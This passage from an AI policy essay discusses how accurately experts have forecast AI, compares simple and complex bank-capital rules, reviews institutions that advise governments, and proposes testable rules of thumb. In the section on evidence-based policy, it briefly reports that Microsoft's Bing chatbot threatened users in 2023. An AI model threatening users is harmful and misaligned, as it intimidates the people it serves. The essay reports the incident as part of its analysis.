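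The evidence that experts expect AI to spread too quickly is weaker. The poor forecasts for robotics and public concern fit that idea, but the revenue forecast contradicts it. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the $4.7 billion mentioned in the survey. That figure was already several months old, and revenue grew almost fivefold from the better estimate of $6.4 billion. Even people with unusually high expectations of AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Revenue is only one measure of economic impact, though, and doesn't show how much more work the customers got done.

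Self-driving taxis will provide a better test. They made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024, and LEAP's experts expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland forecast 2.2%, assuming that the share would only double each year because companies have to deal with new regulations in one city after another.

### Specialists, generalists and crowds

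On the 38 questions scored so far from the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

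The gap between specialists and generalists has since narrowed on AI. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI, by a demanding definition, in 2047, and its experts in 2050. The superforecasters may have known less about AI to begin with, but they seem to have changed their minds faster. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

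In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports a score of 0.22 on his own forecasts for 2017. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a subject was fashionable. Slogans tend to reach officials through much the same kind of enthusiasm and fashion.

Combining forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. If $n$ people give probabilities $p_i$ with an average of $\bar{p}$, then

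$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the average person's Brier score, the first term on the right is the score of the average forecast, and the last term measures how much people disagree. Suppose three people say 10%, 30% and 50%, and the event happens. Their scores average 0.52, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The average forecast can never do worse than the average person, and it gains most when people disagree most. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's answers, which works in a similar way, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend. Averaging couldn't have corrected the Olympiad forecast either, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

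### Whether any of this applies to policy

One objection to these records is that question writers choose questions that can be scored, such as what a benchmark result will be on a given date. "Compute is the bottleneck" has no date or number attached, and someone who is good at predicting benchmarks may be no better at judging it. The scores can also mislead. The 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a later update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so it is unclear what the forecasters had actually predicted.

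The 2022 tournament gives this objection some support. The most and least accurate participants on short-term questions did not differ noticeably in their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. We therefore can't yet use a good record to decide whose long-term view to trust, though 38 questions and a single year are limited evidence.

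Researchers have tried to make larger questions scorable by asking forecasters to predict what people will later say about them. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. LEAP instead uses the majority opinion of its own panel. This method is clever, but its results are easy to misread. LEAP's first report presented forecasts of how many panelists would later choose each description of AI progress as if they were the chances of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

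Even a clearly worded policy claim can be impossible to check, because officials want to know what a decision will change, for instance how far behind China would be without the chip controls. Forecasters can predict China's lag with the controls in place, and those predictions can be checked later, but nobody will ever observe the lag without the controls. Tournaments can still test some of the premises, such as how many chips Huawei will make or how fast training costs will fall. They can't score a good argument that comes without numbers, so the researchers who doubted China's data advantage in 2019 and 2020 have no score.

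## How expert communities could supply better rules of thumb

Officials will keep using short rules, so it matters whether experts can give them good ones. The best evidence comes from bank regulation, because the financial crisis of 2007–08 let economists check which measures of a bank's health had predicted trouble.

### Simple and complex rules for banks

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, gave a speech called *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros 2012) to central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. It started from the simple rule that baseball players use to catch high balls, which also works for a dog chasing a frisbee. Haldane and Madouros thought bank regulators had moved towards complex rules instead. The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I of 1988, was 30 pages long. By 2010 the rules filled 616 pages,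 and a large bank might have to estimate several million numbers to apply them.

Capital is the money a bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio divides it by a total in which safer assets count for less. For example, if a bank has $4 of capital and $100 of assets, half in mortgages that count at 50% and half in government bonds that count at 0%, its leverage ratio is 4%, but its risk-weighted ratio is 4/25, or 16%.

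Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios for about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets in 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, their leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference too large to put down to chance. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups didn't differ reliably.

Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio helped predict the 442 failures, and the leverage ratio didn't. This may be because small banks' risks are easier to measure, or because American regulators already limited leverage, which may have led banks to buy riskier assets instead.

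The amount of data also mattered, because a complex model fitted to few cases tends to fit coincidences rather than real patterns. When Haldane and Madouros used only 100 of the American banks to estimate a model combining five indicators, it did worse than any one of those indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same risk of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, the model beat that assumption but did no better than a measure of just how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held.

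Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested combinations of simple rules on 76 large banks. They added a third measure, the stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's dependable funding with what its long-term assets require. A bank got a warning if it fell below any of the thresholds. The hit rate is the share of failing banks that got a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that did. Up to a hit rate of 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together. Above that, the combination gave fewer false alarms. It also reached the same hit rate with lower thresholds, as the best settings for catching 85% of the failures show:

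| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |
| Each one alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |

The risk-weighted ratio was the worst predictor of the three, and the only one that most regulators had enforced before the crisis. But in North America, where regulators had also limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio predicted better than the leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as an explanation, meaning that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to target it. Other differences between the regions could also explain the result.

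A rule that works for one group can fail for another. Saunders and Willison (2021) applied the same three measures to 118 British banks and building societies. To catch more than 75% of those that got into trouble, they had to falsely flag about 25% of the healthy large banks but over 75% of the healthy small ones. Adding supervisors' scores for how well each bank was run improved the predictions modestly for small banks but not for large ones.

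Complex methods can also predict better than simple ones. *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (Suss and Treitel, 2019) used 3,181 quarterly observations of 170 British banks, and supervisors had rated the bank as high-risk in 57% of them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted these ratings a year ahead better than five other methods, including standard regression. But supervisors can't easily see why it gives a warning.

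### When a simple rule is enough

These results fit the conclusion of *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) that simple methods can do better when data are scarce or rare extremes cause most of the damage. In a later version of their simulations, a complex method for setting capital requirements was given five years of data, and losses exceeded the required capital ten times as often as intended. The method needed about 20 years of data to meet its target. The simple methods never failed for a typical portfolio, but they required about 50% more capital, so some of their safety came from the extra capital rather than their simplicity.

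The team also turned four simple measures into a decision tree. It flagged 82% of the large banks that failed, but also half of those that survived. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first step because its leverage ratio was only 1.7%. The American bank Wachovia passed, although its risky mortgages later helped to bring it down. The researchers knew which banks had failed when they chose the thresholds. All these studies of banks also cover a single crisis, and other measures might work better in the next one.

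AI policy resembles the cases in which simple rules did well. There are only dozens of frontier models to learn from, and methods change from year to year. Developers also know which tests and thresholds apply to them, so a few simple measures are probably safer than a complicated formula, which gives developers more ways to hide a risk, or a single simple measure, which gives them one obvious target. But rapid change also makes simple rules go out of date. A compute threshold from 2023 may fit the models of 2026 about as badly as the large banks' thresholds fit small banks.

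### Who could supply the rules

Several kinds of institution already give policymakers evidence about AI.

| Institution | What it produces | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A review of the evidence by about 100 experts, without policy recommendations | Yearly, with shorter updates in between |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A summary of research by 40 experts, also without recommendations | Yearly |
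| Government institutes, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests of particular models | Weeks |
| Measurement groups, such as Epoch AI | Running data on chips, spending and benchmarks | Days to months |
| Think tanks, such as CSET and RAND | Analyses and policy options | Months |
| Fellowships, such as Horizon | Advisers who work in government offices | The same day |

The institutions with the broadest authority are also the slowest. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report, but its authors control the content. The first full edition, in January 2025, listed scams, biased systems and privacy violations among the harms AI was already causing, but found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking. Since then, frontier models have exploited previously unknown software flaws. The group published two shorter updates,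 in October and November 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly's AI panel, created in August 2025, is too new to judge.

Government institutes can get access to models before release, but they depend on developers' cooperation and on whoever is in power. The American one survived the change of administration in 2025 under a new name, CAISI. Measurement groups are quick and publish their methods, but they have no official standing. Think tanks and fellowships have the clearest record of influence, since people from CSET helped write the 2022 chip controls. They are also the least open, because outsiders can't check what an adviser tells a senator.

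Anyone can send evidence to US agencies during public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research in these consultations, though companies have other channels, such as lobbying.

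It is much less clear that the evidence changes anything. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Another study they cite found that congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of politics read largely different science, and that only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. A rule of thumb from a single think tank may therefore reach only one party, which is a reason to involve a broader panel.

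California is a clearer example of a government using expert advice. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom turned to an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. The group reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law's findings refer to the group's principles. The European Commission has been slower to respond to experts who urged it to revise its compute threshold.

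### How much evidence to wait for

In July 2025, 20 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, including the three leaders of the California group, published proposals for evidence-based AI policy in *Science*. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and track harm afterward. They also want outside researchers who test models in good faith to be protected from lawsuits and account bans. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what is still uncertain. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give one of the field's main conferences a leading role in that work.

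The main objection to demanding evidence is that it can become a way to delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a doctor who told a 1965 congressional hearing on tobacco to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The paper sees a similar argument in the debate over SB 1047, when Newsom and several members of Congress complained of too little empirical evidence. Companies also hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

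Casper and colleagues were responding to an earlier article by many of the *Science* authors, which argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They point out that 5 of its 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. These omissions are a good reason to read the article with care, but they don't refute its argument.

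"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which makes them document and report how they do it. It argues that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because the reports produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

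A little arithmetic explains why the standard of evidence should depend on the cost of a rule. Suppose a disaster would cost $H$ and has a yearly probability of $p$. A rule that costs $C$ a year and removes a share $e$ of the risk is worth having if

$$p > \frac{C}{eH}$$

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. If ten developers each spend $35 million a year on reporting, as in the earlier estimate for SB 53, and this removes a tenth of the risk, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost when $p$ is above 3.5%. For a ban that costs $20 billion a year and removes half the risk, $p$ must be above 40%. All these values are made up, and the formula leaves out what regulators would learn from the reports, which would justify reporting at an even lower $p$.

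The two groups therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Most of the proposals from Bommasani's group in *Science* are process regulation, and the group also warns that tobacco and oil companies exploited uncertainty. The two still differ over compute thresholds: Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely, while Casper and colleagues defend them for reporting duties, where a false alarm only means some paperwork for a company. A crude threshold seems good enough for that purpose, for the same reason that bank supervisors accept some false alarms to catch more failing banks.

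### A format for better rules

Experts could give officials each rule with the conditions under which it applies, an indicator to watch, the value of that indicator at which to drop the rule, and a date for review. This format is an original proposal, and nobody has tested it. The values are judgments that a panel might well change.

| Slogan | Claim with its conditions | Indicator | Number that would overturn it | Review |
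|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is the bottleneck | Developers of frontier models are shorter of compute than of people or data | Price of renting an H100 | A fall of more than half within a year | June 2027 |
| China cannot keep up without advanced chips | While China has about a tenth of America's compute, its best models stay months behind | CAISI's estimate of the lag | Under 3 months or over 20, in two estimates in a row | November 2027 |
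| More training compute means a more dangerous model | Among general-purpose models of the same year, those with the most training compute include most of the dangerous ones | Share of models with a dangerous ability that are above the compute threshold | Below 75% | January 2028 |

The first indicator is a price because prices react quickly to shortages. Older chips normally get cheaper, so a small fall would prove little. Even a large fall could mean that AI companies had run out of money, which the review would have to rule out.

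The limits for China are the shortest and longest lags that the earlier formula gives for a tenfold deficit in compute, allowing for distillation. A lag outside this range would mean that the formula leaves out something important. If China gets many more chips, the rule no longer applies, but this doesn't make it wrong. Naming the measure in advance is essential because estimates of the lag vary so much that each side could otherwise pick the one it preferred.

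The third rule treats a compute threshold like a bank ratio and asks for its hit rate. Testers would also have to examine a random sample of models below the threshold, since otherwise every dangerous model they found would be above it. Suppose there are 50 models above the threshold and 500 below. Testers find a dangerous ability in 12 of the 50, and in 2 of 100 that they pick at random from the rest. That suggests about 10 dangerous models below the threshold, so the hit rate is

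$$\frac{12}{12+10} \approx 55\%$$

The false alarm rate is only about 7%, because 38 of about 528 harmless models are above the threshold. The rule would still fail on these made-up figures. But two cases are very few, and the true number below the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 33, which would put the hit rate anywhere from 86% down to 27%. A government that wants a firm answer would have to test more models.

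No single institution could do all of this well. A scientific panel could agree on the claims and numbers once a year, measurement groups could update the prices, and government institutes could test the models. Fellows and think tanks could then bring the current version of the rules to an official before a vote.

### Objections

Experts such as Humby, Lee and Buchanan coined or spread several of the slogans. The format wouldn't have stopped the experts from being wrong, but it would have made their errors easier to notice. If officials had recorded Lee's five-year forecast together with his warning about a second breakthrough, reviewers in 2023 would have seen that the breakthrough had come and that China was behind.

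Experts also have employers and funders. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, so a consensus formed there would not be independent of industry. The problem extends beyond companies. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Disclosure helps, but having people with opposing interests agree on the overturning number before anyone knew the result would help more. For example, Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite policies on chips, so a number they both accepted would be hard to dismiss as lobbying.

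Sometimes experts disagree too much to produce a rule, as they do about the compute threshold for banning training runs. A panel can still record two numbers and say what evidence would decide between them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how far researchers can replace compute, for instance, depend on research budgets that companies could disclose. If experts can't agree on what evidence would settle the question, they should tell officials that no reliable rule exists, which will sometimes be the case given how often forecasters have misjudged AI.

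The most practical worry is that a rule with conditions won't spread. Haldane had this problem. A month after his speech, Rehm reported in *U.K.'s Haldane* that it was "widely misunderstood". The Wall Street Journal's editorial writers took it as an argument against hiring more bank examiners, and an economics blog as a call to break up the big banks. Haldane had to explain that he was offering banks simpler rules and lighter supervision in exchange for structural reform.

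In the email experiment, expert information attracted state legislators about as well as stories did, so a careful message can get read. A rule can also influence policy without becoming popular. Trapanese's *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk* describes the final version of Basel III as a step toward simplicity. Haldane was not solely responsible for that step, since the agreement had included a leverage ratio since 2010.

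Lawmakers could protect the conditions by writing them into the law. If a compute threshold expired on its review date unless the legislature renewed it, a state that copied the law would also copy the date. Companies would then be less certain about their future duties, and a deadlocked legislature could let a useful threshold lapse. A milder version would keep the old threshold in force but require the government to publish the threshold's hit rate every year.
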